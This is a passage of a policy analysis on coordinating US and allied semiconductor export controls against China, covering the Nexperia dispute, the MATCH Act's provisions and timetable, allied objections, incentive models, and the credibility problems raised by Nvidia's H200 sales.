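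The allies would have considerable economic leverage over China if they acted together. Tan notes that the United States has an annual output of $30 trillion and its allies another $35 trillion or so, and that the United States and the EU together buy more than 30% of China's exports. The Netherlands could not make a comparable threat alone, except perhaps by ordering ASML to stop servicing its machines in China.

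But the Nexperia case would have been a difficult first test of a joint response. Tan treats the Dutch intervention as compliance with the extended Entity List restrictions, while the Dutch government denied acting under foreign pressure. The Netherlands' allies would have been threatening China to defend an export control that the Dutch denied they were enforcing.

Timing would also have been difficult, because China stopped the exports within days of the Dutch intervention. The members would have needed to agree beforehand on the trigger, the list of goods and the legal powers. Tan therefore also wants allies to share information before any of them changes its controls, through a network that would work out how Beijing might respond and who would be hurt. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, since it requires no country to give up sales and might have led Washington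 to exempt Nexperia or delay the rule. But it needs experienced officials, and CSIS warns that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the people who negotiated earlier agreements with allies.

### Whether allies would carry out the threat

A joint response works only if the members agree that coercion has occurred, but a victim that wants a quiet settlement has good reason not to say so. When China allowed Nexperia's shipments to resume, the Dutch minister called it a show of goodwill and suspended his order. He could not have done that so easily if he had already asked a dozen governments to declare that China was coercing his country.

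Members must then accept losses on each other's behalf. Germany and Japan are major exporters of machine tools, so under Tan's plan they would have given up Chinese sales to defend a Dutch decision. Their carmakers also wanted the Nexperia chips back quickly, and an escalating dispute could have delayed that. Tan recognises that this is a lot to ask, and complains that American policy makes it harder. Washington has allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip whose production requires the EUV machines that the Dutch agreed not to sell there.

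Finally, China has to believe that the allies mean it. Suppose China expects to gain *G* from retaliating and would lose *D* if the allies carried out their threat. It should hold back only if *c*, the chance it gives to the allies going through with it, is high enough:

$$c \times D > G$$

With an invented gain of $3 billion and loss of $10 billion, *c* has to be above 30% to deter China. If the threat works only when every member takes part, as Tan requires, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five members of a group do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is just enough. With six members it falls to 26%, which is too low to deter China.

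The assumption of independence is too simple, because governments watch each other and one defection may cause several more. But the example still shows that adding members raises the damage the group could do while making it less likely that the whole group will act. A plan that still worked after one or two members dropped out would threaten China with less damage, but China would have more reason to believe the threat.

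The United States, the most important member, would probably have dropped out first in the autumn of 2025. It made a bilateral truce with China while the Dutch order was still in force, and the Chinese mineral licences it obtained did not cover allied companies without American customers. Washington could have refused to sign unless the licences covered its partners too. A promise to do so next time would require much less of everyone than Tan's trigger, and China would find it easier to believe, because the United States would only have to consider its allies' interests in negotiations it was already holding.

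### Whether protection would make allies reckless

An ally protected against retaliation might take more risks, as people with insurance sometimes do. It could provoke Beijing, knowing that others would pay or retaliate on its behalf. It might also neglect its own stockpiles and keep buying the cheapest Chinese minerals. Countries asked to impose joint countermeasures have particular reason to worry, because they could be drawn into a trade war over a decision they had no part in.

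Partial cover would reduce this problem. If Washington paid half the cost of retaliation, an ally would still have plenty of reason to avoid it. Members could also limit protection to controls they had agreed on together and require each country to hold minimum stocks of critical materials. But limiting protection to agreed controls could leave allies exposed, because China chooses how to retaliate and what reason to give. Under such a rule, the Dutch would probably have received nothing for the Nexperia export stop.

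The objection also assumes that allies are the ones likely to be reckless, but on chip controls they have mostly been cautious, adopting narrower rules than Washington wanted, and later. Washington wrote the affiliates rule, and European and Japanese carmakers suffered much of the damage. Protection might make allies somewhat bolder, but it would also make the United States more careful about what it asks of them. If the United States had to pay for part of the damage, its officials would have a stronger reason to find out beforehand which allied companies a rule would hit.

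## The threat of imposed controls: the MATCH Act

Easier licensing, lower tariffs and protection against retaliation would make joining the American controls more attractive. Congress is close to passing a law that would instead penalize allies that stay out. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment that have the same practical effect as the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to that ally's companies.

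Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and its terms have changed several times since. The latest version is part of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December.

### How the bill would work

In June, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, proposed adding the MATCH Act to the defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the threat works, although the December terms may differ.

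Officials from the Commerce and State departments would first identify "key chokepoint" equipment, which broadly means machines and components that China cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. They would have to consider certain parts, including deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place. They would also list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

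American diplomats would ask allies for two sets of controls. Under the first, an ally would apply a presumption of denial to sales of key equipment anywhere in China and require a licence to service it. This would close the gap that let ASML keep selling its 1980i to most Chinese customers after 2023, because the controls would apply whatever the buyer's factory was supposed to make. Under the second, an ally would apply the same presumption to almost anything sold to the listed factories, including ordinary equipment, and require a licence for servicing there.

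The countrywide controls exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere. The exemption spares Samsung and SK Hynix the worst outcome, so this part of the bill threatens South Korea less than it does the Netherlands or Japan.

The timetable below assumes, for illustration, that the June text became law on 1 January 2027.

| Day | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January | Talks with allies begin |
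| 90 | 1 April | Officials finish identifying equipment and factories |
| 120 | 1 May | Officials report to Congress on the talks and on incentives |
| 180 | 30 June | Officials certify that sales and servicing require an American or allied licence |
| 240 | 29 August | Officials certify that all allies have complied, or list those that have not |
| 300 | 28 October | Last possible deadline, if the commerce secretary grants a waiver |

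Allies could therefore spend the first three months negotiating over machines that Washington had not finished identifying. They would then have five months to change their rules. Officials would also have to certify on day 180 that licence requirements were in place, even though allies would have until day 240 to adopt them.

If any ally fell short, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from that country. It could claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine because it contains a single American part or a single chip made with American tools. It could also forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China, or remove exemptions such as the one Japan and the Netherlands have had since December 2024. For servicing, the bill cites an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars people from servicing an item they know was exported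 illegally.

The department would then write to the chief executives of the affected companies to explain their obligations and the penalties for violating them. ASML would have little chance of overturning the rules in an American court, because the bill adopts a provision of existing law that shields export controls from most judicial review.

The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict. The Battle Act, by contrast, let presidents excuse violations year after year.

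If an ally later adopts everything on the list, American officials "may" lift the US controls, but need not. If the ally then weakens its own controls, officials "shall" reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding that it has done so. Lenient licensing counts as weakening, so the Dutch government could regain the right to license ASML's machines only by deciding most applications the way Washington would.

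### What changed between April and June

The original bill was much harsher. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Baumgartner introduced on 2 April, covered every DUV immersion machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The first Dutch controls had left out the 1970i and 1980i because of their overlay, or alignment accuracy, and the phrase directly addressed that gap.

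The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, kept the House bill's deadlines but had a more diplomatic tone.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on restricted sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
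| Policy on restricted servicing | Denial | Denial | Licence required |
| What officials tell Congress about incentives | Briefing after 90 days | Briefing after 90 days | Report after 120 days |

The longer deadline first appeared on 20 April in Baumgartner's own replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). That text required the secretaries of state, defence and energy to agree to any waiver. The June amendment left the decision to the commerce secretary alone, which made the waiver easier to obtain.

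The change on servicing may matter more to ASML than the extra months, because the company earns more than €1 billion a year from servicing and upgrades in China. The April bill would have required officials to refuse every application to service a machine in a restricted factory. The later House texts require a licence for servicing but do not state a presumption of denial. But they also require officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that the presumption of denial for sales also applies to servicing, or only that the United States and its allies must treat servicing alike.

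The Senate bill would give an administration more room to avoid a confrontation. The House versions require the administration to extend American controls unless officials certify that every ally has complied. The Senate version requires this only for an ally that officials have certified as a holdout, after stating that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. A president who wanted to protect relations with the Netherlands could put off certification by saying that talks were still going on.

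The Senate bill also defines a Chinese machine as comparable to the market leader's only if advanced chipmakers outside China and the other countries of concern would be at least as willing to choose it for mass production. This test is demanding because a Chinese lithography machine could be good enough for SMIC long before TSMC would consider buying one, and the allied equivalent would stay restricted in the meantime.

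### The defence bill of December 2026

Attaching MATCH to the defence bill greatly improved its chances of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members can't easily reject it over one provision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions and also covers water projects and forests.

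Until the text was released on 8 December, it was unclear whether it would include MATCH. That morning, IO+'s *Amerikaanse wet die ASML raakt mogelijk uitgesteld tot 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until the next year. The text released later that day included it.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. McGuire said the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China. That suggests the bill covers fewer machines than it did in April and restricts them through their American parts. The article does not give the new deadline for allies,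 so the 240 days may have changed, and the bill may no longer cover every DUV immersion machine.

The bill looked likely to pass. On 9 December The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to approve the new controls within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, had agreed to include them. But the House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the bill. In July *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that an earlier version had passed the House by only 216 votes to 212, mainly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. In 2025 the White House had also backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove another chip measure from that year's defence bill.

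According to The Business Times, lawmakers rallied behind the chip measures after questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. This final push had little to do with anything the allies did, and a Dutch minister could reasonably complain that ASML was about to be penalized for a scandal at an American company.

The package would also restrict American companies, however. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop them for at least 18 months from selling chips to China that are as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This only partly addresses the Dutch complaint that Washington restricts ASML while exempting Nvidia, because the H200 chips whose sale to China annoyed allies belong to an older and less powerful generation.

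### A report on incentives, and the STRIDE Act

Every version of MATCH from April to June mentions incentives without providing any. Under the June text, officials would report on "any additional incentives needed to encourage adoption of these controls". "Additional" implies that some already exist, but the amendment contains no money, tariff cut or promise of help against retaliation. The Commerce and State departments would have to work out what allies want, and a later law or a separate negotiation would have to provide it.

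The Senate bill goes further in its opening section, which calls a diplomatic agreement using "positive incentives" the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". But that section only expresses the opinion of Congress and does not require anyone to offer incentives, while the provisions on imposing controls are mandatory.

The timetable makes it harder to offer allies meaningful incentives. Under the June text, Congress would receive the report on incentives on day 120, halfway to the deadline. If officials concluded that the Netherlands needed a guaranteed supply of minerals, Congress would have four months to provide the money, and the Dutch would have to settle the terms and change their rules in the same period. Officials could act sooner under their existing powers, for example by granting licensing exemptions, but those incentives have so far persuaded allies to give up very little.

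The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, relies on cooperation, whereas MATCH relies on a deadline. Its central provision, as Just Security describes it, requires the State Department to coordinate controls with allies. This provision offers the Dutch and Japanese no benefit in return for their cooperation. It also overlaps with MATCH, which already directs the State Department to begin talks on the day the law takes effect.

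Coordination has some value to an ally. Dutch officials would probably have liked to settle the affiliates rule with Washington before it helped set off the Nexperia crisis. Regular talks could also reassure each supplier that the other was adopting the same controls. But talks don't make up for lost sales, so STRIDE offers allies too little to count as the inducement alongside MATCH's threat. The Business Times also did not list STRIDE among the three export control bills in the December package, although the defence bill contains a State Department authorisation act that could include a similar duty.

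### The case for a deadline

The sponsors argue in the April House bill that America's adversaries "are exploiting gaps in the current export control regime". Recent history supports this claim. Chinese companies stocked up before the first allied controls and kept buying older immersion machines long afterwards. By 2024 Washington was asking for limits on servicing, which the Netherlands still hasn't adopted. An ally has little reason to finish talks while its companies earn money from the delay.

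A deadline that applies to everyone also makes suppliers less afraid of losing orders to each other. The Netherlands has been reluctant to act alone partly because Nikon and Canon might take ASML's orders. Under MATCH, a Japanese company could not gain much from its government's refusal, because American controls would replace the missing Japanese ones. In the earlier invented example, that fear raised the necessary incentive from $2 billion to $3 billion. A credible deadline could save Washington the extra $1 billion, even if the governments involved did not trust each other.

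But with a public deadline, Chinese buyers would know how long they had to stockpile. ASML expects to sell China about €8.9 billion of equipment and services this year. At that rate it would sell nearly €6 billion in 240 days even without a rush to buy, though MATCH would cover only part of that. The June text acknowledges the danger of stockpiling but requires officials to describe what they are doing about it only if they use the waiver. The bill is meant to end stockpiling, but it could set off another round unless allies restricted sales while they negotiated.

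The deadline may also be too short for an ally that wants to comply. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven. Without the waiver, both would have missed the 150-day deadline in the original bill. They would have met the 240-day deadline in the June text, but only if the clock had started after they agreed. Counting from the American rule of October 2022, when the pressure began in earnest, Japan took about nine months and the Netherlands nearly eleven, both longer than the June text allows even with the waiver. Their 2023 controls were also much narrower than those MATCH would require.

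That last difference may be the most important. In 2023 allies could adopt only part of the American list. Under the June text, an ally that adopts nine-tenths of the controls would still miss the deadline, although Washington would presumably need to impose only the remaining tenth.

The bill also has a commercial purpose, which weakens its appeal to allies. The June text forbids a waiver that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to companies from allied supplier countries. American toolmakers have a fair grievance if they must give up Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese companies can still take. But a Dutch official could read the waiver rule as an attempt to protect Applied Materials as well as national security.

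### Responses from Europe, Japan and China

Dutch opposition hardened as the bill advanced. In mid-November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that The Hague objected to both the loss of sovereignty and the economic risk. Parliament then urged Congress not to pass the bill (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026), and on 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would write to Congress as well (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington starting on 9 December.

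The Dutch have a real sovereignty objection, apart from any concern for ASML's profits. Their government already refuses to let ASML sell China its best machines, and says that it should decide which others to restrict. MATCH would let the government keep that power only if it made the choices Washington wanted. The money at stake also helps explain why the protest is so strong, since JPMorgan's estimate implies that ASML could lose about half of its Chinese business under the bill. Parliament left some room for compromise by asking Congress not to pass the bill "in this form".

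The European Union has taken the Dutch side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export controls together rather than impose them on one another, according to IO+. The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, since a law that restricts ASML until the Dutch government changes its licensing comes close to the kind of pressure the instrument covers. But doing so would start a trade fight with the United States, and it would need support from the many member states that have no chipmaking equipment companies.

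Japan may have as much reason to worry as the Netherlands, since IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could hit. Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers in several kinds of equipment, so it has more at stake in whether a rule binds every country or only Japan. Japan also has stronger security reasons than the Netherlands to keep advanced chips from China. If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, the United States would have to impose its controls on only one of the two main suppliers.

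China objected well before the final text appeared. In July, when lawmakers moved to put MATCH and two other chip bills into the defence bill, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That statement was aimed at Washington, but China could use the legal powers it gave itself in April against companies of any nationality that obeyed the new US rules.

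### Whether a threat helps an offer

Past threats have worked best when Washington asked for little. The Dutch took over the licensing of ASML's 1980i after Washington had begun restricting it, at almost no cost to the company. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler threatened the Netherlands and Japan with unilateral action over backfilling. Almost a year and a half later, the Dutch were still resisting limits on servicing. The threat may have persuaded them to join Pax Silica without getting them to adopt a control, and they lobbied against MATCH at the same time.

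The MATCH Act would make the threat more believable because a president could not so easily trade away a control that Congress had ordered by statute. The Commerce Department, by contrast, suspended its affiliates rule after 41 days as part of a deal with Beijing.

A more believable threat should reduce the incentive that an ally needs, but by less than the earlier inequality suggests. That inequality assumed that an ally enjoys the security gain, *S*, only if it joins. If Washington would impose effective controls anyway, China doesn't get the machines in either case, and the ally gains security without lifting a finger. Staying out is then worth *q*(*S* − *C*), where *q* is the chance that Washington acts and *C* is what its controls would cost the ally. The smallest incentive, *T*, that makes joining worthwhile becomes:

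$$T = L + pR - S - q(C - S)$$

As before, *L* is the profit lost by joining, *p* the added chance of retaliation and *R* the damage it would do. With the same invented numbers, *L* and *C* are $2 billion each, *pR* is $2 billion and *S* is $1 billion. The incentive Washington must offer is then $3 billion minus *q* times $1 billion. Raising the chance of American action from 50% to 100% lowers the incentive from $2.5 billion to $2 billion, so the threat alone wouldn't persuade this ally even if American action were certain.

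The saving disappears if the threat adds enough to the political cost of agreeing. In this example, an increase of more than $500 million would leave Washington worse off than before. That cost can't be measured precisely, but the Dutch case suggests that it is substantial. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have promised to do everything they can to stop the bill. If they later adopted the same controls in exchange for an American benefit, opponents would accuse them of surrendering Dutch sovereignty and taking payment for it.

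How Washington makes the threat therefore matters. A private warning, followed by an agreement that both governments could present as their own, would press an ally without forcing its ministers to take a public stand. The talks of January 2023 looked something like that, since Washington had already acted alone and all three governments kept the terms quiet. Congress can't make a private threat, because it has to publish its bills and vote on them. But it could have written an actual benefit into the law, which would have given Dutch and Japanese ministers something to show for complying.

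### Letting Washington take the blame

Some allies might privately prefer to have the controls imposed on them. A government that adopts its own control has to defend it to its parliament, to Beijing and to the companies that lose money. If Washington imposes the rule, the government can protest loudly and tell China that it had no choice. The machines stay out of China either way. By this reasoning, the Dutch campaign against MATCH is useful even if it fails, because it puts the government's opposition on record.

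If many allies thought this way, MATCH would produce few matching controls. The United States would have to enforce more of its own rules in countries whose officials did not want to help. It would depend on companies to report their own sales and on American investigators to catch violations abroad, whereas Dutch customs officers and prosecutors would enforce a Dutch licence requirement. A resentful ally might also encourage its companies to replace American parts, but this would be a slow way to escape the rules because the bill would cover almost any machine that contains a modern chip.

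The Dutch government might escape direct blame for controls imposed by the United States, but China could still punish Dutch companies for complying. Under the regulations it issued in April 2026, China could penalise ASML, the largest Dutch technology company, for obeying an American rule that the Dutch government had opposed.

This could make joining more attractive. Suppose that in the invented example the ally would face a 20% chance of retaliation if it joined, and a 15% chance if it stayed out and its companies obeyed the American rule. Joining would then add only 5 percentage points to the risk, or $500 million of expected damage instead of $2 billion. If American action were certain, the incentive Washington had to offer would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. The more willing China is to punish companies for obeying Washington, the less an ally gains by leaving the decision to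 Congress.

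## The case against paying allies, and the replies

In the last invented example, an ally certain that the United States would act would still want $500 million before it joined. Whether Washington should pay is a separate question. Park argues that Washington should offset its allies' costs, because it cannot slow China's progress much without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The full argument for paying has five premises and fails if any of them is false.

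| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The United States needs its allies' controls | Allies suspect that American toolmakers need them more than American security does |
| The controls cost some allies much more than others | Few people dispute this, though Miller thought the costs fairly shared in 2023 |
| Those costs keep allies from joining | Allies gain security by joining, so payment rewards the ones that hold out |
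| Washington can offset the costs | No package could match China's market or its hold on minerals, and Washington doesn't keep its promises |
| The cooperation is worth the price | Controls speed up China's own equipment industry, so the cooperation loses its value |

### Paying countries that hold out

ITIF tells Seoul that restricting technology with military uses is in South Korea's own interest, because it would slow China's technological catch-up and make South Korean companies more trusted suppliers. If so, the United States would be paying South Korea to do something it ought to do anyway. The Trump administration seems to reason similarly. Tan describes its suspicion that allies exploit American wealth, and urges European governments to dispel the impression that they are free-riding.

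Paying allies could also encourage them to delay adopting controls. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their 2023 controls without recorded compensation. If the United States paid South Korea $2 billion for similar controls in 2027, the Japanese and Dutch governments would conclude that they had joined too early, and would hold out for payment next time. The United States can't observe how much an ally values its own security, so a government that would join for nothing has an incentive to say it needs the money.

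The objection doesn't account for how the security gain is spread. Suppose a control is worth $1 billion to each of five countries, but only one of them makes the machine. Adopting the control would cost that country $4 billion in lost profit and expected retaliation, leaving it $3 billion worse off, so it should refuse. Yet the control is worth $5 billion to the five countries together, which is more than it costs. If the other four paid the supplier a little over $3 billion, all five would come out ahead, and the four would be paying their share for a control that benefits them too. On this reasoning, the United States should not be the only country that pays.

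Two allies accepted narrow controls without payment, which supports the case against paying allies. But the Dutch have resisted limits on servicing since at least 2024, even though the security argument for those limits is much the same as for the narrow controls. Costs therefore probably do deter allies once they are large enough.

Washington can make delay less rewarding by offering the same terms to every country that has the control in place, including early adopters, and by lowering the offer over time. Some of the money would then go to governments that had already joined for free. That is wasteful in the short run, but otherwise every ally would learn that the last to join gets the best deal.

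### Whether any package could be large enough

Allied officials made a version of the scale objection in 2024, when they told Alan Estevez that the United States could absorb more retaliation than they could. Washington's offers since then do look tiny beside the Chinese market. The Pax Silica Fund is worth $250 million, while ASML alone expects to sell China about €8.9 billion of equipment and services this year.

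That comparison exaggerates the problem, because an incentive only has to cover the profit lost to a new control. JPMorgan estimated that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's revenue by a tenth, or about €4.5 billion a year at this year's sales. If half of that would have been profit, ASML would lose about €2.2 billion (roughly $2.5 billion) in profit a year. The whole Pax Silica Fund would cover about a tenth of one year's lost profit.

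The United States has spent far more than that on chips at home. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided over $50 billion in subsidies and a 25% tax credit for some manufacturing projects, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2023). That much money would cover ASML's estimated loss for about 20 years. Foreign companies can claim the subsidies too, but they must promise not to expand their chip manufacturing in China. So Congress has already paid foreign companies to limit their business there, on a scale that would matter to an ally. But it did so in return for factories in the United States, and a grant to build a chip plant is of little use to ASML, which makes chipmaking tools.

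The harder part would be persuading Congress to compensate ASML, a Dutch company that pays its shareholders billions of euros a year. A benefit to the Netherlands as a whole, such as a guaranteed supply of minerals or a share in joint research, would be easier to defend in Washington but worth less to ASML.

The objection is much stronger for minerals. Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China after more than a decade of looking for other suppliers. No sum of money could have replaced Chinese supplies in the few weeks carmakers had after the Nexperia export stop.

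If the worst case is unlikely, a payment to an ally doesn't have to match the full damage it would cause. In the earlier example, $2 billion was enough to cover a 20% chance of $10 billion in damage. China responded mildly to the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 and 2024, and a full mineral embargo would cost its own exporters a lot. But a minister who fears that car factories will close won't be reassured by a low probability. Washington can therefore plausibly pay allies to adopt controls that China dislikes, but probably not controls that China would use its mineral dominance to stop.

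### Selling chips to China while asking allies to stop

Allies also have to believe that Washington will keep its side of the bargain, and Nvidia's sales to China have given them good reason to doubt it.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. That effectively stopped the sales, according to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). By August the administration had changed its mind, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to the Associated Press's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026).

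On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January, saying in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case if they met security requirements. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to pass through the United States for laboratory testing. Washington collects its 25% as a tariff on that import, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

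The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Only months earlier, he had threatened the Netherlands and Japan over backfilling.

Beijing turned out to be the more reluctant party. Tencent and ByteDance received their first H200s only in August 2026, under import licences that China grants case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong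 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Those sales of $2.4 billion about equal the sales ASML expects in China in an average quarter this year. If the 25% tariff applied to the full amount, the US government would have collected $600 million, more than twice what it has announced for the Pax Silica Fund.

The Dutch have a particular grievance. The H200 can't be made without EUV machines from ASML, a Dutch company that gave up selling them to China, yet an American company then sold China the chip. Tan writes that this shows allies that burden-sharing is "a one-way street". Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thought the message of the earlier 15% deal to the Dutch government and ASML was "you're on your own". Rostoum asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines if Washington sells permission to export.

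The administration has a serious defence of the chip sales, which Matthew Eitel sets out in the same collection as his colleagues Cytera and Rostoum. Chinese companies that can buy American chips, the reasoning goes, will have less reason to buy Chinese ones. But ASML can say the same about lithography machines, and its chief financial officer more or less did in October. A government that accepts the argument for Nvidia will struggle to explain to the Dutch why it doesn't apply to ASML.

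### Other changes of course

An ally might forgive one exception for a politically powerful company, but BIS also suspended its affiliates rule after 41 days, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before most of it took effect, and ended the special status of Korean-owned factories in China. More than a year after telling its officials to ignore the diffusion rule, BIS was still only planning to repeal it formally, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

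BIS also stopped adding to the Entity List, with 143 new entries in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, by Miller & Chevalier's count. Washington still asked Taiwan to help enforce the list, and in their February trade agreement Taiwan promised to cooperate on restricting dealings with the companies on it.

Some partners have received new restrictions soon after offering cooperation. On 15 November 2026, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, BIS released a rule to stop Chinese customers from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The rule adds Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to the countries that need licences, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It has a real security purpose, but it applies to Singapore despite the declaration and to Malaysia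 despite its promise a year earlier to cooperate on export controls.

Doubt of this kind makes every incentive more expensive. If an ally needs $2 billion to join and thinks a promise has a 50% chance of being kept, Washington has to promise $4 billion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that controls on AI infrastructure work only while Washington is willing to maintain them, and the same is true of the rewards for joining them.

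Washington can avoid some of this by delivering its concessions first, which is why Taiwan's negotiators pushed for early tariff cuts. An ally could also write its own control so that it lapses if the United States licenses comparable sales by American companies. That would protect the ally and give a president a reason not to make an exception for an American company. But a single exception could then end the whole arrangement.

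Congress can make American restrictions harder to reverse, though H200 sales would still be possible under the AI Overwatch Act. Washington's stronger defence is that it kept its restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment throughout, so American toolmakers have not been allowed back into the business it asked ASML and Tokyo Electron to leave.

### Who would negotiate

Even a president who wanted a lasting bargain would need people to work out its terms. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics, found that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the division that handles licences and rules had changed hands since the start of 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that the office for export control talks with allies had no staff.

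Those who left include Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, and Eileen Albanese, a former director of its national security controls office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Their expertise matters because small technical choices decide what a control does. For example, an alignment threshold determined whether the first Dutch controls covered ASML's 1970i and 1980i. A negotiator who didn't understand that threshold could easily pay for a control that left out the machines China wanted most.

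BIS also chose to talk less with allies. In March 2025 Kessler told officials that the United States would decide which controls it wanted from allies, and then "we're going to go and get it". Kessler said of long-running negotiations, "we're just done with it" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues*, 2025). The bureau had recently paused approvals for staff to travel to Wassenaar and similar bodies. CSIS's *Management Matters* says BIS effectively severed relations with foreign partners. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was still asking in a letter whether BIS staff were allowed to hold routine discussions with key trading partners (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

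Kessler's approach has a rationale. Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, recommends that BIS act alone while working with allies on complementary controls, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025). The Biden administration did much the same in October 2022, and Dutch and Japanese controls followed within a year. But that administration had experienced officials to send to The Hague and Tokyo. After leaving BIS, Borman warned that American negotiators need to know whether a country has the legal authority and political will to impose a control. Borman also thought trade talks could weaken controls, as Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) reported.

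A person familiar with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. Its 2026 budget rose by 23%, though most of the new money is for enforcement. Other departments can do some of the work. The State Department recruited 25 signatories to Pax Silica, and BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. However, CSIS's *New Momentum* expresses doubt that the State Department has the technical knowledge to decide how the foreign direct product rule should apply. The government can hire new negotiators, but replacing the lost experience will take years.

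### Security or market share

Some allies suspect that American export controls are partly meant to protect American business. In January 2023 Andrew Grotto, a Stanford researcher writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, found this scepticism among officials and business leaders in Seoul, Tokyo, Taipei, Amsterdam and Brussels, who thought Washington might be using security as cover for bringing manufacturing jobs home. Grotto explains that allies had once trusted the United States on export controls partly because it opposed industrial policy, but that tariffs on allied steel and subsidies for American factories had since damaged that reputation.

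The suspicion has some basis. American toolmakers want their foreign rivals to face the same limits. CSIS's *New Momentum* describes the MATCH Act as an attempt to close gaps that put American producers at a disadvantage, and the bill's June waiver rule protected those producers' technological lead. Since 2025 the US government has taken a share of the proceeds from chip sales that it had blocked on security grounds.

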